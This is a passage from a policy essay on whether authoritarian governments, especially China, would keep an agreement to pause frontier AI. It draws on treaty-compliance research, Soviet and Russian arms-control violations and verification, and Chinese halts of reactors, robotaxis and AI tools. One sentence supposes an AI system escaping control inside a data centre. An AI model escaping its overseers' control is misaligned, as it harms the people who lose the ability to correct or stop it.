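Members are sixteen times less likely than non-members to build the weapon, even though the treaty has had no effect. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that selection explains much of the high compliance that other scholars had celebrated. Most treaties require little more of states than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues called a treaty deep if it requires states to depart far from what they would otherwise do, and they reasoned that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because members have more to gain by cheating. A halt to frontier AI would be about as deep as treaties get, because leading developers would give up something they badly want.

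Researchers have tried to separate the effect of a treaty from the motives for joining it, most famously in a dispute over the International Monetary Fund. Members that accept Article VIII of its rules promise not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that governments were less likely to impose restrictions if they had accepted the article. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the Fund had encouraged governments to accept it once they were able to comply, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared when a model accounted for the decision to sign. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered by comparing signatories with non-signatories that had been similar beforehand, and still found that the commitment had an effect.

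They disagreed partly about how to handle factors that researchers cannot observe. Matching similar countries accounts only for differences that appear in the data. Von Stein also tries to account for hidden motives, but the results depend on assumptions about those motives that nobody can fully check. For an AI treaty, the most important hidden factor would be the ruler's private beliefs about losing control.

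Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed the same problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), a study of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They estimated each state's general willingness to accept such commitments from the other treaties it had joined, and controlled for it. Members of the treaty were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence in this section that an arms treaty can restrain its members as well as attract states already inclined to comply. However, the treaty has inspections, and the finding concerns states that did not have nuclear weapons. The treaty lets five states keep theirs, including the United States and China, whereas an AI agreement would have to restrain the countries already in the lead.

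Some governments join treaties they do not intend to keep. The standard example is the UN Convention against Torture, which dictatorships that torture have often signed. James Vreeland (2008) found that dictatorships with several political parties torture more and sign more often than other dictatorships. Where parties exist, more people dare to oppose the government, so there are more potential victims and more pressure on the ruler to make an easy concession such as signing the treaty.

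James Hollyer and Peter Rosendorff (2011) proposed that authoritarian governments sign the Convention Against Torture and go on torturing to show their opponents that they intend to hold on to power whatever happens. Signing shows this because it exposes torturers to the risk of prosecution if they lose power. Consistent with this explanation, they found that authoritarian governments that signed stayed in power longer, and that torture did not end after they signed.

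An AI treaty without inspections would invite the kind of signature Vreeland describes, since a ruler could take the diplomatic credit and continue the prohibited work. The comparison with the torture convention is limited, because a suspected violation of an AI treaty would give every rival a reason to race, while one government's torture does not tempt others to start. Torture also protects the ruler who orders it, and an uncontrollable AI might not protect the ruler who builds it.

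### Personalist rulers and nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are a better comparison for frontier AI than import payments or torture, because a ruler may see them as protection and foreign governments see them as a danger. For years researchers found almost no link between regime type and the pursuit of nuclear weapons. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks 2014) argued that earlier studies had missed a link by treating all autocracies as one group.

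Personalist rulers have unusual reasons to want nuclear weapons. Many keep their armies weak because of the guardianship dilemma. Saddam Hussein restricted communication between senior officers so severely that the Iraqi army could hardly plan or train. Nuclear weapons deter foreign enemies, and the scientists who build them are in no position to stage a coup. Personalist rulers also have fewer people to persuade when a nuclear programme is very expensive or brings sanctions. Frontier AI may have some of the same appeal, although its scientists might be more of a threat if they controlled systems that the ruler depended on.

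Way and Weeks's 2012 draft covers 1946 to 2009 and uses two lists of when states pursued nuclear weapons. Personalist regimes were pursuing them in 5.4% of their years in power by one list and 7% by the other, compared with 2.7% and 2.1% for all other regimes. In regressions limited to countries with economies large enough to pursue nuclear weapons, the odds of pursuit were about five or six times higher under personalist rule.

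Those figures partly reflect failure, because a regime adds to them every year it keeps trying without success. Libya, for instance, pursued the bomb from 1970 to 2003, according to one of the lists. *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, from Stanford's CISAC, cites research showing that personalist dictators are more likely to seek nuclear weapons but less likely to get them. Way and Weeks therefore also estimated the chance of starting a programme in a given year among states that had not yet begun one. In their basic model, that chance was about two and a half times higher for personalist regimes. The estimate rests on only 15 to 17 programme starts, depending on the list, and is only marginally significant in some versions of the model.

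Way and Weeks also deliberately left out many of the usual control variables. Personalist rulers get into more conflicts, and conflict is a reason to want nuclear weapons, so holding conflict constant would remove part of the effect they were trying to measure. The link between personalist rule and seeking nuclear weapons held even when they added such variables, and when they dropped North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time. Part of the link may still reflect the rulers themselves rather than the institutions, because people who want absolute power may also want the most powerful weapon. Park, in *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?*, examined 1,400 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000 and concluded that leaders' personality and experience drive the decision to seek nuclear weapons.

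### China after collective leadership

Way and Weeks measured personalism with eight questions, including whether the leader personally controls the security forces, whether high office depends on the leader's favour and whether specialists consider the Politburo a rubber stamp. Their index classifies Mao as a personalist ruler, but not Jiang Zemin, who led China in the 1990s. Their data end three years before Xi Jinping took power. Since then Xi has filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies and removed several of the army's most senior generals, so China would probably now score closer to Mao's rule than to Jiang's. Way and Weeks note that China's large professional bureaucracy can still obstruct some policies, but they also count Stalin's Soviet Union as personalist despite its bureaucracy.

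If Xi's China belongs with the personalist regimes, the finding that single-party states are as credible as democracies no longer applies to it. Still, Weeks's percentages cannot be applied directly to a treaty with China. Her results hold when she leaves China out, which makes them more reliable as a general pattern but also means that China had little effect on them. The nuclear study is even less useful for understanding how China changed. Countries drop out of its main models once they have nuclear weapons, and China first tested one in 1964, so those models do not compare Mao with his successors.

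A forecast can start from these averages and should then be adjusted using evidence about China. The averages are least useful on the most important question here, which is whether fear of losing control would restrain a personalist ruler. The studies cannot show this because no ruler in these datasets had to decide whether to give up a technology that might take power from its owner. Nuclear weapons, for example, do not act on their own. The studies suggest only that few people at home could restrain a personalist ruler who did not fear losing control.

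The same concentration of power could make an agreement easier to reach. If Xi came to believe that AI threatened the Party, he would have the freedom Goldfien attributes to Gorbachev and Sadat. Few officials could stop him from signing an agreement, or stop him or a successor from abandoning it later. A foreign government would therefore want an agreement that takes time to leave. A government that has only promised to stop training can resume overnight. If its largest computing clusters are already in monitored facilities, it would first have to expel the inspectors or build new clusters, which would give its rivals some warning.

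## How the Soviet Union, Russia and China have kept arms-control agreements

The same government can keep one arms-control treaty while breaking another, which averages over many countries cannot show. Between 1988 and 1991, the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev destroyed 1,846 missiles, as a treaty with the United States required. During the same years, it ran a huge germ-weapons programme in breach of another treaty. The leader, the Party and the generals were the same in both cases, so regime type alone cannot explain the difference.

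### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates Moscow's decision to build a new generation of germ weapons to between 1969 and 1971, so the government was already violating the convention's main provisions when it signed. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian organisation. Alibek, a former Biopreparat insider, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* that the country stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox.

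The wish to avoid technological surprises, which is supposed to make rulers restrain AI, helped persuade Soviet leaders to start the programme and break a treaty. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, urged them to apply genetic engineering to weapons, and Zilinskas thinks he probably warned them that the Americans would do it first. President Nixon had publicly ended the American programme in 1969, but the KGB told Soviet weapons scientists in briefings that it was continuing. Zilinskas concludes that the leading biologists cared little about weapons and "played the military card" to get money for a backward field.

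The Soviet Union also continued its germ-weapons work despite the danger to itself. In 1937 a scientist at an earlier germ-warfare institute unknowingly infected himself with plague, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died. The Kremlin moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. Zilinskas also reasons that Soviet planners could have used contagious germs against North America but not against China, because an epidemic there might have spread to China's neighbours. The Soviet government could reduce its own risk by choosing where to do the work and whom to target. A ruler who thinks AI can be contained may likewise move dangerous work to a more isolated site and continue it.

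In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed 68 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, although a military biological facility stood upwind. The United States suspected a weapons accident, but records at the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, show that the American biologist Matthew Meselson doubted the official account. Other scientists pointed out that the spores might have come from defensive research, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. After the Soviet collapse, Russian and American researchers could interview survivors and read Russian health records, and they traced the spores to the military facility, as The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports. Without a right to inspect, foreign governments could not prove a violation for more than a decade.

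Gorbachev's policy of openness did not extend to the Soviet biological weapons programme. Hoffman (2010), *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published Kremlin papers that show how officials protected it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and began to describe the programme. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier Soviet denial, and the Foreign Ministry gave way the next day. After the American and British ambassadors protested in May, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent Gorbachev a very selective account. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Hoffman concludes that officials lied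 to one another, to their president and to the world.

It isn't clear how much Gorbachev knew before that May. If he knew little, a leader's sincere wish for restraint may be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the people running a secret programme have every reason to hide it from him too. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted that the Soviet programme had broken the convention, and he tried to shut the programme down. Zilinskas writes that the Defence Ministry undermined him by keeping its biological institutes open and secret, and that Russia never gave American and British experts the access to these institutes it promised that September. Vladimir Putin later reversed the admission, and Russia again officially says that the Soviet programme was defensive.

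### What satellites and inspectors could see

Gorbachev destroyed the missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 of its own. American inspectors counted Soviet missiles at their bases, watched crews destroy them, and kept a permanent post at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk. Soviet inspectors had a matching post in Utah.

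The inspectors visited only the sites that the two parties had listed, so they missed missiles of a banned type, the SS-23, in other countries. East Germany disclosed in 1990 that it had SS-23s, which Moscow had supplied before the treaty was signed, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them as well. An AI inspection regime that relied on declared data centres could likewise miss a cluster in a friendly country.

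A radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, is an intermediate case. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide a national missile defence. In 1983 American satellites photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space. In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty, and the government agreed to take it down. Pasechnik defected that same month, and within weeks Shevardnadze's colleagues were deciding to keep lying about the anthrax work, which satellites could not see.

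The INF Treaty does not show that inspections make authoritarian states honest, because Gorbachev wanted the treaty. It removed American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and he had decided that the Soviet missiles were not worth keeping. This is the selection effect again, since Moscow let inspectors watch it do something it was willing to do. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that the uncertainty created by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. That would fit Gorbachev's case, and it would also mean that a foreign government may have to wait for such uncertainty in the other state before it can reach an agreement.

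### Why inspections are so hard to agree

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit arms, even when both would save money, because inspections can reveal too much. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat. A state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to expose cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal.

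In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. The watched state has no reason to cheat if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects such a programme before it succeeds. *S* is the total the deal saves the two sides, and so the most the cheating side can lose. *G* is how much better off the cheating side would be with the new weapon than if caught and punished, *k* is the cost of the programme, and *δ* discounts the future.

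In an invented example that leaves out the discount, *λ* is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 60 − 1, or 5, and monitoring has to catch at least 44% of secret programmes in each period. A more powerful weapon, with a *G* of 90, raises that to 78%. If monitoring that catches more than 60% would reveal so many military secrets that the watching state would break the deal, the two sides can still agree to limit the weaker weapon, with monitoring that catches between 44% and 60%, but they cannot agree to limit the more powerful one. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed no military secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon.

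This problem is worse for closed regimes because inspectors there would find more that the ruler wants to hide. Coe and Vaynman contrast a country where a free press reports on public affairs and civilian firms own the relevant sites with one where the government controls the press and the army runs the sites. In the closed country, an inspector might also learn about corruption, a weak economy or dissent among officers. If that lowered the safe limit in the example from 60% to 40%, no agreement would be possible even on the weaker weapon.

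A closed regime that keeps its word can look like one that is cheating, as happened in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspectors. Captured recordings show that his officials worried about what inspections would reveal to his enemies. The office that hid the weapons also guarded his life, his palaces were large enough to conceal laboratories, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

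Democracies have also resisted inspections to protect their secrets. Britain did so between the world wars because it did not want France to discover how poorly armed it was. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept the same at home. The Soviet leadership, meanwhile, concluded that its generals opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect real secrets. The negotiators of the INF Treaty solved the secrecy problem by limiting inspectors' access. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of the others. For AI, the equivalent would be a device that reports how large a training run is without exposing the model.

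AI's civilian uses would also make it harder to inspect than missiles. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that cooperation suffers when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and when the technology is deeply embedded in the economy. The missiles banned in 1987 had no civilian use, but the same data centre can train a chatbot, a weapon or a tool for the secret police. According to an article in War on the Rocks, some nuclear agreements also rested partly on both sides accepting parity, while a winner in AI might gain a lasting monopoly. That would make *G* larger and so require more intrusive inspections.

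A ruler's fear of losing control has the opposite effect. In the example, a ruler who puts *G* at 20 or less would keep the deal without monitoring. But the other government cannot observe *G*, so it has to design the inspections for a ruler who might be lying about it.

### Russia after the inspectors left

The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia later developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, and from 2014 the United States publicly accused it of testing the missile in breach of the treaty. According to American intelligence, Russia flew the missile to long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other types, and then to short range from a mobile one. Together, these tests allowed Russia to develop a weapon that the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation, and NATO did not endorse it until late 2018. Inspections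 might not have stopped Russia from developing the missile, since Putin had been complaining that Russia's neighbours could own such missiles and Russia could not. But they would have made the work much harder to hide and given the United States better evidence to show its allies than secret intelligence.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that detecting violations is not enough, because the United States is so reluctant to endanger an agreement by acting on them that it keeps complying long after its opponent has stopped. There is some evidence for this. Pasechnik had already described Biopreparat when President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, and Bush did not mention it. But the United States complained about Krasnoyarsk for six years, and it eventually left the INF Treaty over the 9M729.

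New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed regular inspections. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), he cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) says he was trying to discourage American aid to Ukraine. In a dispute over Taiwan, Beijing could likewise suspend inspections of its data centres to discourage American aid to the island.

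Russia said it would still observe the limits. The United States withheld its own data and refused visas to Russian inspectors in response, but it also kept to the limits (US State Department 2025). Nobody could then be sure that Russia was keeping to them. An assessment quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". When a limit suits an authoritarian state but inspections don't, the state will probably stay close to the limit, perhaps slightly over it, and its rivals won't know whether it is complying.

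In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification. Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia's foreign minister then promised to respect the limits for as long as the United States did (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Arms-control negotiations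 had still not begun by December (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

Russia's behaviour suggests a real interest in knowing how many warheads the United States will deploy. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits New START and the treaties abandoned before it with providing this kind of predictability. But Putin has offered only the part that is easy for him, which is to keep a ceiling as long as the United States does too. He has not offered to let the inspectors back in.

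### Chernobyl and the duty to report

The Soviet Union's cover-up of the Chernobyl accident led to a treaty within five months. Reactor 4 exploded early on 26 April 1986. Moscow announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout and Swedish diplomats had begun asking where it came from. The announcement was a few sentences long, and Kyiv went ahead with its May Day parade. In a televised speech in mid-May, Gorbachev proposed an international warning system. That August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a surprisingly frank report, though it blamed the operators and played down flaws in the reactor's design. On 26 September governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union, the United States and China signed it that day.

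The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. The state responsible must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the time, place and nature of the accident. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, and the convention has no inspectors or penalties.

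The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is the nearest precedent for an agreement to report AI incidents, and in some ways it is encouraging. A secretive regime accepted a duty to share bad news about its own technology quickly, and doing so did not reduce its military power. Gorbachev also had a selfish reason to agree, because the next reactor to explode might be in another country and the Soviet Union would then want to be warned.

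The Soviet Union could not hide the Chernobyl accident because its fallout was detected in Sweden. Russia has been less open about later accidents that it could still deny. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied responsibility and notified nobody. When an explosion during a weapons test near Nyonoksa killed five Russian nuclear specialists in August 2019, several Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped sending data abroad. If an AI system escaped control inside a Chinese data centre, other countries would not detect it unless it spread to foreign networks. A reporting channel for AI would probably work best for accidents that outsiders had already noticed, and worst for accidents in military laboratories.

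### What China gave up, and for what

China used to condemn non-proliferation treaties as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly. In the 1980s it helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme and sold medium-range missiles to Saudi Arabia. Evan Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) traces China's gradual change of course up to 2004, and Shirley Kan's Congressional Research Service reports continue the record of its exports and promises to 2015. China made many of these promises just after the United States had imposed or threatened sanctions, or offered something in return.

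| Year | What China did | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised to follow international guidelines on missile exports | France was also joining the treaty; Washington lifted missile sanctions |
| 1994 | Promised not to export missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km | Washington lifted sanctions imposed over missile sales to Pakistan |
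| 1996 | Promised no help to nuclear sites outside international safeguards; stopped testing and signed the test-ban treaty | Washington was considering sanctions over magnets sold for Pakistan's uranium centrifuges |
| 1997 | Ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention; promised no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Beijing wanted American civilian reactors, which Washington approved in 1998 |
| 2000 | Promised not to help other countries build nuclear-capable missiles | Washington waived sanctions for past sales |
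| 2002–04 | Published a missile export control list; joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group | Washington had sanctioned more Chinese firms |

Medeiros concludes that American diplomacy had a significant and lasting influence on China's non-proliferation policy. The timing in the table supports him, because China often acted when sanctions were at stake, and it would have had no reason to do so if it had simply changed its mind about proliferation. He also gives weight to China's wish for good relations with Washington, its slow acceptance of non-proliferation as a norm, and its growing ability to control its own exporters.

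Pressure worked best where China had little to lose. Beijing gave up nuclear cooperation with Iran, but it kept building reactors in Pakistan, its partner against India, even after joining a suppliers' group whose rules would normally forbid it. China's restraint also depended on US policy on other issues. It reportedly shipped M-11 missiles to Pakistan in late 1992, soon after the United States agreed to sell fighter aircraft to Taiwan. China's own interests shifted as India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006, which put three nuclear programmes on its borders and gave it more reason to worry about a fourth. Pressure seems to have produced China's early promises, but self-interest probably did more to make it keep them later.

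The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that China can accept intrusive inspections. International inspectors have visited Chinese sites, including commercial chemical plants, hundreds of times, and China declared former weapons facilities to them. But China says it has no chemical weapons, and if that is true, it gave up little by accepting inspections. In its compliance reports since 2021, the United States has declined to certify China's compliance, citing research on drugs and toxins that could have military uses.

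The nuclear test ban required more of China. China had tested 45 times and the United States more than a thousand, so China stopped with far less data for designing new warheads. Neither country has ratified the treaty, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that in February 2026 two American officials accused China of conducting a nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling the explosion to hide it. China denies this. If the accusation is true, China broke the only commitment in this list that restricted its own nuclear weapons.

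China has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons. Its disarmament ambassador said in February 2026 that China would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first. A Pentagon assessment cited by the Congressional Research Service expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030. China has a reasonable argument, since both rivals have far more, but the same argument would apply to AI as long as China believes it is behind. Nothing in its arms-control record shows China openly accepting a ceiling on a capability while it was trying to catch up, and an AI pause would require that.

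### American withdrawals

The United States, which would be the other party to an AI agreement, has itself withdrawn from several agreements. President George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences. President Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, although IAEA inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to its enrichment limits. He left the INF Treaty in 2019, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned. In 2020 he left the Open Skies Treaty, which had allowed unarmed surveillance flights, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*.

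If voters punished leaders for abandoning agreements, American presidents should have lost support for leaving the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and the Iran deal. But Trump had campaigned against the Iran deal, so leaving it kept a promise to his supporters. The INF case is different because Russia had violated the treaty first. The United States left the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal mainly because a new president disliked what an earlier one had agreed to.

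The United States has usually been more open about abandoning its commitments. It left the ABM and INF treaties publicly and gave the six months' notice that each required, so Russia knew what was coming. The Soviet Union gave no warning about Biopreparat, nor did Russia about the 9M729. A free press and Congress also make long American violations harder to hide, though not impossible. In the late 1990s the CIA secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Its lawyers considered the work defensive, and journalists revealed it only in 2001. That summer the United States had also rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because they might expose its biodefence work and its drug companies' secrets.

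Beijing might study the Iran deal most closely, because Iran accepted both limits and inspections. After the United States left the deal, Iran gradually exceeded the limits, and in early 2021 it stopped applying the additional inspection rules. By 2024 it was expanding a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the US State Department. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years. The inspections may have added little to the target list, since Western governments already knew where the main sites were, but that is unlikely to do much to reassure a ruler deciding whether to admit foreign inspectors to the country's largest data centres.

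## When China has stopped risky technologies and when it has hidden accidents

China has accepted few foreign limits on its technology, but it has often halted technologies at home, sometimes within days. It has also been slow to admit some of its accidents. Both matter for AI because a ruler who wants to avoid surprises must be able to stop a technology and find out in time that something has gone wrong.

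### Reactors and robotaxis

An earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. China first said that the accident would not affect its own nuclear plans, according to ENR's *Fallout From Japanese Disaster*. On 16 March, however, the State Council, China's cabinet, suspended approvals of new nuclear plants and ordered an inspection of every existing nuclear facility, as Caixin's *China Suspends Nuclear Power Plant Approval* (2011) reports. At the time, China was adding reactors fast enough to meet its 2020 target five years early.

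Most of the work already under way continued during the freeze. World Nuclear News' *Three Chinese reactor projects underway* lists four approved units that the government suspended and a fifth project that it delayed, while building continued on 25 others and existing reactors kept generating power. But the government was slow to lift the freeze. Inspectors had found no major safety problems by the end of 2011, yet in February 2012 the State Council sent both their report and a new safety plan back for changes, according to Harvard's Belfer Center.

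The freeze ended on 24 October 2012, after nineteen months. World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy* reports that the State Council would now approve only a few projects a year, all using newer "Generation III" designs. The council also ruled out inland plants until after 2015, according to NRDC's *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards*.

China's pause in reactor approvals is good evidence that it will, for the sake of safety, slow down a technology it badly wants. The accident happened in another country, yet China stopped approvals within five days. A serious AI accident in the United States might have a similar effect in Beijing. However, no rival gained a military advantage while China reviewed its reactors, and the state-owned companies that built the plants could absorb the delay.

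Robotaxis are a harder test because Chinese companies are competing with American ones. On the evening of 31 March 2026, about a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a safety routine that stopped them where they were. Other cars ran into some of them, and one passenger spent almost two hours on an elevated road. The emergency stop itself created the hazard, which is a reason to plan in advance how to shut down any AI system that people depend on.

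Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In April three central agencies summoned officials from cities with robotaxis, and China stopped issuing new licences, according to unnamed sources in *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. Companies could not add cars or enter new cities, but Baidu's competitors kept their existing services running. The agencies finished an industry-wide review in late June, and some cities were granting permits again by late July, as The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports. Baidu's cars were back in three Wuhan districts by 3 August, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

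The review may have made the cars safer. A draft national standard completed in June would require them to cope with a lost connection without remote help. But by late July neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, so other cities and foreign regulators could learn little from the accident.

### Games, exams and chatbots

China also stops technologies that it thinks disturb society. Every video game sold there needs a licence, and in March 2018 the state stopped issuing them. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Regulator Reboots Game Approval After 9 Months* attributes the halt to a reorganisation of the cabinet, while a Reuters report carried by NDTV (2018) also cites growing criticism of games as violent, addictive and bad for children's eyesight. Licensing resumed that December. By then a new ethics committee under the Party's propaganda department had reviewed twenty games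 and banned nine. The first batch of approvals included eighty games, but none from Tencent, the industry's leader.

In August 2021 the regulator stopped issuing licences again, as the state limited children to about three hours of online games a week. Companies could still submit games during the freeze, and officials told them what to change. A studio part-owned by Tencent said Tencent had asked it to remove English words, avoid the colour red and drop terms such as "headshots", according to a Reuters story in the Cyprus Mail (2022). Licensing resumed in April 2022, after firms had complied and the industry had begun to cut jobs. About 14,000 game-related companies closed during the freeze, though some would have closed anyway. Hong Kong Free Press (2022) reports that Tencent went eighteen months without a major licence.

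The halt most often mentioned in connection with AI took place during the university entrance exams that began on 7 June 2025, and lasted only a few hours at a time. About 13.4 million students sat the exams. *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi turned off photo recognition during exam hours so that nobody could photograph a question and ask for the answer. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photographs but refused to help with test papers.

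No published order seems to have required the companies to restrict their AI tools during the gaokao. They acted voluntarily, according to Nanyang Technological University's *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), though many observers assumed that someone had coordinated them. In late May 2026 they told state television that they would do the same again while keeping everyday functions on, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026). A few days earlier, Doubao's customer service had told reporters that photo-based problem-solving would stop, although no official notice had arrived, and iFlytek had said it expected every major model to have some limits, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026).

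So China can get competing AI companies to switch off the same function across the country at the same time, perhaps without a formal order. But the companies lost almost nothing by doing so, because their competitors had switched off the same function and it was back within hours. No company had to stop training a model.

Chinese companies gave up more in July 2026. In April, the internet regulator and four other agencies had issued rules for AI services that imitate people and form emotional bonds with users, according to a University of Cologne blog. ByteDance and Alibaba decided to close the features in Doubao and Qwen that let users create their own AI characters before the rules took effect on 15 July, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. Users were attached to these features, but the features were a small part of each company's business and had little to do with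 how capable its models were.

### The company that grew too powerful

When regulators blocked the share sale of Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, their most visible motive was political discipline. Ant was due to start trading on 5 November 2020 after raising about $35 billion, more than any company before it. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, had accused regulators of stifling innovation in a speech. The regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day.

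The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) gives the reasons for the suspension in a single paragraph. The exchange cited two articles of its listing rules and said that Ant might no longer qualify because of the meeting with regulators and "a change in the regulatory environment". The regulators had thus created the grounds for the suspension. The exchange set no date or condition for resuming the share sale.

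Hackett (2020), in *Why regulators sidelined Ant Financial’s record-setting IPO*, took the halt as proof of who was in charge in China. Ant also posed a real financial danger, because it arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but left banks to bear nearly all the losses from defaults. Regulators had known this for years, though, so the timing suggests Ma's speech mattered. That fits the theories of elite rivalry, which also imply that a ruler might leave a dangerous AI laboratory alone as long as its founder stayed loyal.

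### Which halt comes closest to an AI pause

| Halt | Main motive | Who acted | Time from trigger to halt | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New reactors, 2011–12 | Physical safety | State Council | 5 days | 19 months | New safety plan and stricter design rules |
| Game licences, 2018 | Social order, after a reorganisation | Games regulator | No single trigger | 9 months | New regulator and ethics committee |
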